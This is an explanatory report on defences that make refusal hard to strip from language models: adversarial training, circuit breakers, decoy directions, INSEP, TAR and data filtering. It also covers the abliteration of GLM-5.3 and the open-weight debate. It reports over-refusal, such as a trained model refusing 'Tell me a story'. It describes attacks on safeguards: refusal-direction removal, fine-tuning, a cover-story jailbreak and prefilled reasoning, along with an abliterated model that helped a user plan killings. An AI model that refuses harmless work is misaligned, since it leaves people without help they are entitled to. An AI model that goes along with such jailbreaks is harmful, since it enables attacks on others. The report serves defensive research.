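Adversarial training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The clearest example is the R2D2 version of Zephyr, which answered only 42.5% of the 40 harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues gave it. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were nearly all commands, so it seems to have learned to refuse commands.

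Common benchmarks missed this because they give the model exam questions without chat formatting. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the formatting to 5,700 such questions, the R2D2 model refused 308 and their own version of Zephyr refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. Their other models each refused at most 20.

Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate in a sample of real conversations from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3. The Llama-3 increase, four more refusals per hundred conversations, would be a lot for a commercial service. ReFAT seems to cause fewer unnecessary refusals. With ReFAT, Llama-3 answered 98% of safe questions that sound dangerous, about the same as before. Mistral's rate on these questions fell from 92% to 88% with ReFAT, compared with 84% after training with embedding attacks and 80% with R2D2.

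This training usually makes models modestly less capable. Combined embedding and latent training lowered Llama-3's score on a broad knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%. In the embedding-space experiments, MT-Bench scores fell by up to 1.8 points, which is hard to dismiss. Xhonneux and colleagues found a trade-off between robustness and usefulness when they varied the training settings, and one extreme produced a model that was very robust but useless.

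### When the attacker holds the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can alter its activations by more than the bound ε used in training. Casper and colleagues perturbed activations to prepare models for unknown inputs, and said explicitly that they were not defending against an attacker with access to the activations. Xhonneux and colleagues tested their own models against embedding attacks of unlimited size. Every model failed, though they withstood attacks within the training bound better than the original models did.

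Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers resisted even unlimited embedding attacks, which succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral. A month later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the test with a stronger attack and achieved a 100% success rate on both models. This is little evidence of what people who can only send text could do, but it means the harmful knowledge was still in the weights and still reachable.

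Removing the refusal direction is a more practical worry because it takes so little effort. Training against bounded perturbations helps a bit. In tests by Yu and colleagues, training against embedding attacks lowered the success rate of this edit on Llama-3 from 53% to 37%. On Mistral the rate fell from 86% to 67%, but ordinary refusal training alone lowered it to 70%. On Gemma the edit succeeded 64% of the time after embedding-attack training and only 44% after ordinary refusal training. Most of the apparent protection on Mistral and Gemma could therefore have come from additional refusal training.

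Latent training may even make the refusal direction easier to find. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the latent-trained model, against 54% in the original and 49% in the version trained on embedding attacks. The researchers had expected the perturbations to spread refusal over many directions.

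They then removed each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. The embedding-trained model refused 38%, the original 20% and the latent-trained model 17%. The gap between the last two is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that latent training made the model more vulnerable, only that it didn't clearly help. But the direction taken from the latent-trained model was also the most effective one against the other two models, which fits the idea that latent training had produced a cleaner refusal direction. The experiment tested the original, untargeted form of latent training on one old model.

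The broadest test so far appeared in November 2026. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, applied seven defences to eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and attacked each with four kinds of permanent weight edit and one attack that supplies the opening of the answer. They scored the results so that a broken model could not pass for a safe one:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of knowledge kept

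Harm is averaged over the five attacks. Without a defence, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.50 for harm and its weakest behavioural measure was 0.95, so it scored 0.50 × 0.95, or about 0.47.

| Model | Undefended | Circuit breakers | Latent training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
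| Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Circuit breakers had the best mean of these three defences, but nearly all of their gain came from Llama and Mistral, and they made almost no difference on the other six models. Latent training beat the undefended model on six of the eight. It would have had the highest mean if not for Llama-3.2 1B, where it cut harm almost to zero by refusing so broadly that it rejected 86% of harmless requests. ReFAT did worse than no defence on five models.

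The ReFAT result is the most surprising because Yu and colleagues had reported a large improvement against this kind of edit. On Qwen2.5-7B, the benchmark's harm score after the standard removal of the refusal direction was 0.80 with no defence and 0.73 with ReFAT. The benchmark used permanent edits and let the attacker choose the most effective version for each model, whereas Yu and colleagues tested different models with an edit very close to the one used in training. ReFAT may also need settings chosen for each model, which the benchmark's main comparison did not provide.

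How well circuit breakers work depends on their settings. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model with default circuit breakers was almost indistinguishable from the undefended one on most measures, including harm. When Brugere and colleagues searched 100 configurations, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.76. They could not run the same search for latent training.

The ranking warrants caution because the benchmark comes from a paper proposing one of the competing defences. That defence, built specifically against permanent weight edits, came first with a mean of 0.80. The benchmark does not include embedding-space training on its own, which had held up best in the comparison by Abbas and colleagues. It also doesn't test fine-tuning the model on harmful examples or optimising against the defended model to find a new refusal direction, though anyone with the weights can try both.

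## Making refusal harder to remove from published weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can attack it on their own computers as often as they like without being monitored. They need to succeed only once, and can then share the altered model. The developer has to act before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

A defence can be useful without stopping every attacker. It can make removal require more time, data or expertise, or tie refusal so closely to the model's other abilities that removing it damages them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that someone willing to use a large share of the original pretraining compute could train an unguarded model instead. A defence's usefulness therefore depends on how removal compares with the attacker's other options.

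Alternatively, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that it has less to reveal if refusal fails.

### Longer refusals

Most chat models refuse in a stock sentence or two. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that these short, uniform answers concentrate refusal in one direction, making it easy to isolate. They had GPT-4o write 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, the refusal itself, and then the ethical reason for it. Asked about forging email addresses for phishing, the model explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and then describes the harm.

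The researchers fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and on 5,711 ordinary answers. They then removed each model's refusal direction from its weights, choosing the direction that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of answers coherent.

| Model | Refusals before and after removal, original | Refusals before and after removal, longer refusals | Knowledge test before and after removal, longer refusals |
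|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 21% | 100% → 93% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93% → 15% | 100% → 91% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94% → 14% | 100% → 97% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

Removing refusal also did more damage to the retrained models. Two of the three lost about five points on the knowledge test, while the largest loss among the original models was between one and two points. This is the result a defender would hope for, and it would be consistent with refusal having become entangled with other abilities.

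Removing refusal also brought the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts closer together, but less so in the retrained models. The distance between them shrank by 38% in the original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and by 13% in the retrained one. Retraining made less difference in Llama 2, where the distance shrank by 26% in the original and 18% in the retrained model.

The study did not include a model trained on the same number of short refusals, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of extra refusal training. Extra refusal training alone explained much of the apparent protection in some of the earlier tests by Yu and colleagues. The study also did not measure over-refusal, and Brugere and colleagues note that it used only one method of estimating the refusal direction.

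### Misleading the attacker's estimate

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave refusal where it is and try to make attackers remove something else. An attacker usually estimates the refusal direction with the difference in means. The defence rewires a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests also produce a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. The size of this decoy is

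decoy = s·βa²·sigmoid(βa)

Here a is the activation's reading along the refusal direction, and s and β set the decoy's strength. With both set to 1, a harmful request with a reading of 4 produces a decoy of 15.7, while a harmless request with a reading of 0.5 produces a decoy of 0.16. The harmful and harmless averages then differ by 3.5 along the refusal direction and by about 15.6 along the decoy, so the attacker's estimate points mostly at the decoy and has a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to the true refusal direction.

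A misleading angle is not enough to protect refusal. On Llama-3 8B, removal succeeded 85% of the time with no defence and 72% with random decoys. The full method therefore simulates the attack during optimisation and adjusts the decoys until the attacked model behaves like the intact one, which reduced the success rate to 1.8%.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, with decoys | Safe questions answered, before → after defence |
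|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 85% | 2% | 95% → 92% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 85% | 5% | 98% → 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 8% | 95% → 100% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 67% | 0% | 80% → 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 0% | 94% → 92% |
| GLM-4 9B | 87% | 2% | 97% → 91% |

One run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, while the four trained defences in the comparison take 1 to 15 hours. The total time is longer because the researchers tried 15 settings for each of two variants on every model. Scores on the knowledge test fell by at most 1.3 points.

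The decoy defence was weaker against an automated tool that searches for effective weight edits. On Llama-3 8B, the tool succeeded 18% of the time against decoys, compared with 89% against no defence and 1.3% against RepBend, a defence that retrains the model. Muhamed and colleagues suspect that retraining spreads refusal over more of the weights than their small edits can. An attacker who adapted to the defended model over eight rounds overcame every defence they tested, with success rates reaching 65% against decoys, 58% against RepBend and 75% against circuit breakers.

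Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker does no fine-tuning and has no copy of the original model. Because of the second assumption, the defense can't protect models that are already public. A hosting site could add decoys to its own copy, but anyone could download the unprotected original elsewhere.

Brugere and colleagues target the same estimate with their own defence, INSEP, which came first in the November 2026 benchmark. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless activations overlap along the refusal direction, measured by

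separability = (difference between the averages)² / (variance of harmful + variance of harmless)

Suppose harmful requests average 8 along the direction and harmless ones average 2, each with a variance of 1. Their separability is 36/2, or 18. If training moves the averages to 5.5 and 4.5 and raises each variance to 4, separability drops to 0.125, and the difference in means carries little information. Other penalties keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as before, so refusal has to depend on something besides that direction.

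On Qwen2.5-7B, the most damaging of the five attacks scored 0.17 for harm with INSEP and 0.85 without a defence. The attackers' sample requests largely overlapped with those used to train the defence, although the paper also reports protection when they did not. INSEP might also stop a hosting company's probe from working if the probe detects harm along the same direction.

Hiding the refusal signal can also damage the model. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that cause refusal with random stand-ins and edits later weights to match. Truong reports that after attempts to remove refusal, the method raised refusal by 2 points on Llama-3 8B and 15 on Gemma-2 9B, though Gemma's harmful output stayed about the same. When Brugere and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, harm scores were very low under most attacks, but nearly half the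 answers were incoherent.

### Training against fine-tuning

An attacker can also fine-tune the whole model on harmful examples. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to prepare models for this with a method called TAR, which solves

minimise over θ: λ₁ × average of L(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after someone has fine-tuned them. L measures how well the attack worked, R penalises the loss of ordinary abilities, and the two λs set their relative importance. At each step, the algorithm runs simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps, measures the result, and changes the original weights so that the same attacks would work less well. To save computation, it treats each attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

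The choice of L was crucial. When the researchers rewarded a high prediction error after the attack, the error rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then fell back. Rewarding uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions worked better, and eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

TAR was tested on Llama-3 8B with multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing would score 25%. The comparison method, RMU, tries to erase knowledge from an already trained model by scrambling its activations on the unwanted subject.

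| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These are averages over as many as 26 fine-tuning attacks, typically of 500 steps. TAR resisted most of them but did worse against some that differed from the simulated ones. It also lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, which is a large drop for a developer competing on ability.

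TAR protected refusal much less well than it protected restrictions on knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time with TAR and 73% with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 8.1 for the original model.

Later studies have found problems with this approach. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, left TAR out of their comparisons, citing two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's text less fluent. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports this weakness in TAR and another defence, SEAM. *TamperBench* (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 models and found that current defences added during safety training largely failed.

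### Leaving the knowledge out

According to O'Brien and colleagues, these failures all occur because training a finished model seldom changes its knowledge deeply enough to prevent recovery. They therefore trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, after removing biology documents that could help someone cause harm.

A keyword list flagged the roughly 8% of documents in the pretraining collection that contained at least two suspect terms. The stricter filter discarded all of them. The milder filter used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute.

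The filtered models scored near chance on biology questions when they judged each possible answer separately, and performed no worse on unrelated subjects. They resisted fine-tuning on biology text for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as defences added after training did. They also kept their protection when the researchers simulated a legitimate user's ordinary customisation, while circuit breakers did not.

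O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They think getting good data may be the greater obstacle. The team that built the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions and the accompanying documents put the cost at more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

Filtering training data limits a model's dangerous knowledge but doesn't protect against bad intentions or bad behaviour. A filtered model can still use a dangerous document that a user supplies or that it finds through a search tool. Adding circuit breakers helped in that case and resisted more kinds of attack than filtering alone, but no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack tested. Filtering also seems to do little about toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, because these don't depend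 on a small set of facts. For example, a filtered model that has lost its refusals could still write a threatening letter.

The researchers also tried adding documents with false biology to make the truth harder to learn. This did not convincingly help and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still made the models familiar with the subject.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences available, but warns that nobody has established which training text produces which abilities. Filtering whole documents is also imprecise. If an article about hydroponic farming mentions salmonella, deleting the article removes the information about farming too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medical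 knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. Restoring the lost ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning data after token filtering as after RMU.

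Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical tokens out of the training data made refusal training more effective on medical questions, even though a model without medical knowledge might be expected to have trouble recognising them. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

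Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they take one step that makes the medical documents less likely instead of more. They then count how much medical text an attacker needs before the model predicts such text as well as an unfiltered one:

| Defence, 1-billion-parameter model | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
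|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering and suppression | 2.09 million | 20× |

The advantage over document filtering was only threefold at 113 million parameters, so suppression seems to work better in larger models. Suppression had little effect on general text but made the models somewhat worse at biology. Two million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens.

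Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning in Glarou and Jaggi's study and withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two counts can't be compared directly. Glarou and Jaggi compare the fine-tuned model with an unfiltered one that had no extra training on medical papers, so an attacker can probably close much of the gap by teaching the filtered model how such papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions and larger models.

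Nobody has shown that these results hold for the largest models or for truly dangerous knowledge. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The genome model Evo 2, for example, was trained without data from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Yet *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) says that, before its own experiments, nobody had tested how well such models resist fine-tuning.

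### Comparing the defences

| Approach | What it protects | What it has withstood | Cost in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer refusals | Refusal | Removal of one direction; no fine-tuning test | About 1 point of knowledge |
| Decoys | Refusal | Standard removal in six model families; no fine-tuning test | Up to 1.3 points of knowledge, some over-refusal |
| Overlapping activations (INSEP) | Refusal | Four kinds of weight edit; no fine-tuning test | Almost none on Qwen2.5-7B |
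| TAR | Refusal or chosen knowledge | Many attacks of about 500 steps; later tests less favourable | About 11 points on other subjects |
| Document filtering | Chosen knowledge | 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | None found on unrelated subjects |
| Filtering and suppression | Chosen knowledge | 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone | Little overall, more in related subjects |

The evidence is strongest for filtering, but only the original developer can use it, and they have to pretrain a new model. Longer refusals, decoys and INSEP can be added to a finished model at much lower cost. They make the easiest kind of removal harder, but we don't know how well they work against someone willing to fine-tune the model. A developer could reasonably filter the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data and make refusal harder to remove for everything else.

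### What a convincing test would show

An attacker chooses a method after seeing the defence, so success against a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. On Llama-3 8B, Muhamed and colleagues found that standard removal of the refusal direction succeeded only 7% of the time against latent adversarial training and 4% against ReFAT. The automated tool succeeded 82% and 85% of the time against the same two models, close to the 89% for the undefended model.

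Averages can mislead in the same way. In the benchmark by Brugere and colleagues, latent adversarial training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average harm score over five attacks from 0.50 to 0.35. But its score under the most damaging attack was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model, so the training gave no protection against an attacker who could choose among the five.

An adaptive test should therefore assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Testers should design attacks for that defence, including fine-tuning on data the developer never saw, refine them over many attempts and report the best result. They should also record how much computing power, data and skill each level of success required. This is more informative than a pass or fail because the defence is meant to increase those requirements.

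They also need to check the attacked model's answers to both harmful and ordinary requests, since a broken model can be mistaken for a safe one. The defence has worked if the model produces gibberish only after an attack, but not if the developer had already broken it.

Evaluating a defense also requires several training runs. Truong's method averaged 0.42 on the benchmark's overall score for Qwen2.5-7B, with a standard error of 0.20 over three runs, so a single run could have made it look either useful or worthless.

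Ideally, people other than the inventors would run these tests. *TamperBench* describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which papers use different attacks, assumptions and measures. The benchmark by Brugere and colleagues is broader than most, but it omits longer refusals, and the decoy method appeared too late to be included.

Even a demanding test gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Whenever Tamirisa and colleagues found an attack that broke an early version of TAR, they added it to their tests, but other teams still found weaknesses in the finished method.

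## Who can edit a model, and what that means for release

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its refusal direction and share the edited model, but someone typing into a chat window can't remove it. A developer's choice of how to release a model therefore determines who can steer it and who can watch for misuse.

### Four levels of access

Most people use a model through a service that receives and returns text. The weights stay on the developer's computers, so only the developer can steer the model. Every defence covered so far can apply. The developer can also run a monitor on every request, close an abuser's account, or fix a weakness for all users at once. Attackers can still send jailbreak prompts, but they have to find ones that work without seeing what happens inside the model.

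A company can also offer steering as a service, letting users turn chosen features up or down while the weights stay private. The company decides which features to offer, caps their strength and records each edit. Korznikov's team showed that feature labels are a poor guide to which features are safe to offer. Steering can also cause errors in the company's probes. To avoid this, the company can probe the user's request at a layer before the edit, or have a separate classifier check the finished answer.

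Outside auditors sometimes need to read and edit activations in a model that the public can't download, for example to suppress its awareness of being tested. They may also need its safeguards switched off. Contracts, identity checks and control of the machines then have to prevent misuse. If the auditors work on the developer's computers, they can run their edits without holding a copy of the weights.

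Anyone who downloads a model's weights can steer it, and the developer can't see what they do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation running such a model has to handle access control, logging, monitoring and safety testing itself.

| Access | Who can steer | Who can monitor | Defences that still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only service | The developer | The developer | All |
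| Service with steering controls | Users, within the provider's limits | The provider | All, if the provider retests them under the edits it allows |
| Outside auditor with internal access | The auditor, by agreement | The developer and the auditor | Mainly contracts and control of the machines |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Whoever runs the copy | Only what is in the weights: refusal training, hardening and missing knowledge |

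### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company judged the model so capable at this that it held back the weights for two weeks after the August 14 launch while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then released all 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model.

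On September 29, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's test of those safeguards. The researchers made an abliterated copy of the model and ran both versions on three public benchmarks of harmful requests. Wright (2026) reports the results in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*. The original refused about 90% of the requests on each benchmark, while the edited copy refused 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. Anthropic found no significant loss of ability in the edited copy.

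In one transcript, the edited model listed ethical reasons not to help a user who wanted to kill people, then tried to help anyway. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can recognise harm without refusing.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the work took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Both figures are far above the $5 that Arditi and colleagues estimated in 2024 for a 70-billion-parameter model, but neither would stop an organised criminal group. An attacker would also have to rent or own data-centre hardware to run GLM-5.3.

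Anthropic also tried two easier ways around the refusals. The researchers ran each method 50 times in a simulated world:

| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Does it work on Claude's service? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that the attack is an authorised exercise | 64% | No, Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | The interface does not allow it |
| Abliteration | 100% | The weights are not available |

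Anthropic reports that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But only the first attack in the table is a direct comparison. The other two failed because they require access that Claude's users don't have. The test therefore supports Anthropic's decision to keep its weights private, but it does not show that refusal would be any harder to remove from Claude's weights.

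The first row also applies beyond open weights, because a cover story needs only text. GLM-5.3's refusals would be weak even if Z.ai offered the model only as a service. Z.ai could add classifiers to its own service to catch such requests, but because it also publishes the weights, strict monitoring would mainly lead determined attackers to download them instead.

### How dangerous is the model underneath?

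Removing refusals matters more when the model can do serious damage. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. Vonk reports these figures from the two:

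| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic: full takeover of open-source programs | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI: ExploitBench, also the source of the first row | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| CAISI: ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |

GLM-5.3 is nearly level with Mythos Preview in Anthropic's figures but far behind the best American models in CAISI's. Part of the difference between the two results comes from scoring. Anthropic counted only complete exploits in each attempt, while CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success.

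The two assessments also used different comparisons. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. CAISI used the best American score it had, and estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US models. The assessments therefore agree quite well about how capable GLM-5.3 is.

Other evaluators report similar gaps. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". The security company Irregular ranked it the same way in its own tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, puts the previous generation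 of open models, including GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject. Vonk notes that the company competes with Z.ai's cheaper model, doesn't release its own weights, and ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. That interest may have influenced Anthropic's wording more than its measurements. Anthropic wrote that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" and, according to Vonk, did not mention the two weeks of hardening. But its finding that refusal is easy to remove matches two years of research on other models. It also matches the 7.5% refusal rate reported for a modified version by someone who promotes the idea of an unrestricted GLM-5.3 and has no reason to help Anthropic.

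### Modified models in circulation

Few people need to make the edit themselves, because others share finished copies. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public site for AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models under tags such as "abliterated" and "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release. The count doesn't show how capable these models are or how many people use them, and some may have been fine-tuned rather than abliterated.

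Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals can do these things, but its maker may not have designed it to. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. When Stokel-Walker's article appeared in November, the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other uploaders were still marketing models for offensive use. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

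A rule about intended purpose is hard to apply to model weights, because two models can behave identically even if one is advertised for cyberattacks and the other for free expression. If the hosting site acts mainly on descriptions, an uploader can keep a model online by rewording its description. To act on behaviour instead, the site would have to test thousands of models and decide how much refusal is enough, and it would probably remove many that people use harmlessly.

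### The dispute over open distribution

Critics of this trade are most concerned about its scale. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the edited models to everyone without restriction. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, said that abliterated models were "certainly problematic" and that people could now get close to the best capabilities whatever their intentions.

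Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship". Weidmann argues that the edit simply turns a model into "an answering machine" and doesn't mean that anyone will use it for harm. Weidmann is right that an edited model doesn't reveal its user's intentions. Refusal training also blocks harmless questions, as earlier sections showed, and adults may reasonably object to a company deciding what they can ask. But the edit removes justified refusals along with mistaken ones, and someone who shares the model can't limit who receives it.

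In July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter after reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on domestic use of Chinese open models. He argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying the leading companies' prices. This broader defence of open weights doesn't depend on removing refusals. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

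Huang also claimed that open models are easier to make safe because a broad community can inspect the weights and find dangerous flaws. Research on steering partly supports this, since most of the experiments in the preceding sections, including those that led to defences, needed open weights. But finding a flaw doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Someone misusing a model has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses, unlike software users, who install security patches to protect themselves.

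Both sides of the debate over open-weight models have a financial interest in it. Nvidia sells the processors that run these models, and its purchase of Hugging Face gives it an interest in hosting them too. Open-weight models threaten the business of leading AI companies, and Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who says that those companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't make either argument wrong.

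### Defenders who need a model that complies

Security teams often attack their own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, a practice called red teaming. For this they need a model that will write an exploit or analyse malicious code. If the model refuses, they can be worse off than their attackers, who may already have a model that complies.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Hugging Face, after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, found that closed models would not do what it needed to defend itself and used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The essay also describes a smaller case, in which Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from the author's team. Some defenders also have code, logs or vulnerability reports that they can't send to an outside company, so they need a model that runs on their own machines.

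These cases are a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for abliterated models. Hugging Face's example involved GLM-5.2, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had to remove its refusals first. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", which may help explain why it complied.

Developers of closed models offer vetted access as an alternative. Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking. Anthropic says trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Vetted access lets a developer help defenders without giving everyone the same capability. However, the developer decides who counts as a defender, and a company that hasn't registered may not have time to do so during an attack.

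### Have serious attacks followed?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October that people had exaggerated the danger. GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public sign that much had changed. Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert thought such a release would have led to more security incidents, but that it would have sped up existing trends rather than created a new kind of risk.

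Within weeks, software makers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the argument and largely stood by it, but admitted to being nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software.

Lambert rightly points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw. A rise in disclosed vulnerabilities can also be partly good news if it means that defenders are finding flaws first.

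Events since then have made Lambert's position harder to defend, though they don't refute it. At the end of November, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) listed several weeks of incidents, including a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at several software companies. The list mixes attacks with ordinary failures, such as a router upgrade that grounded flights, and it doesn't connect any incident to a modified open model.

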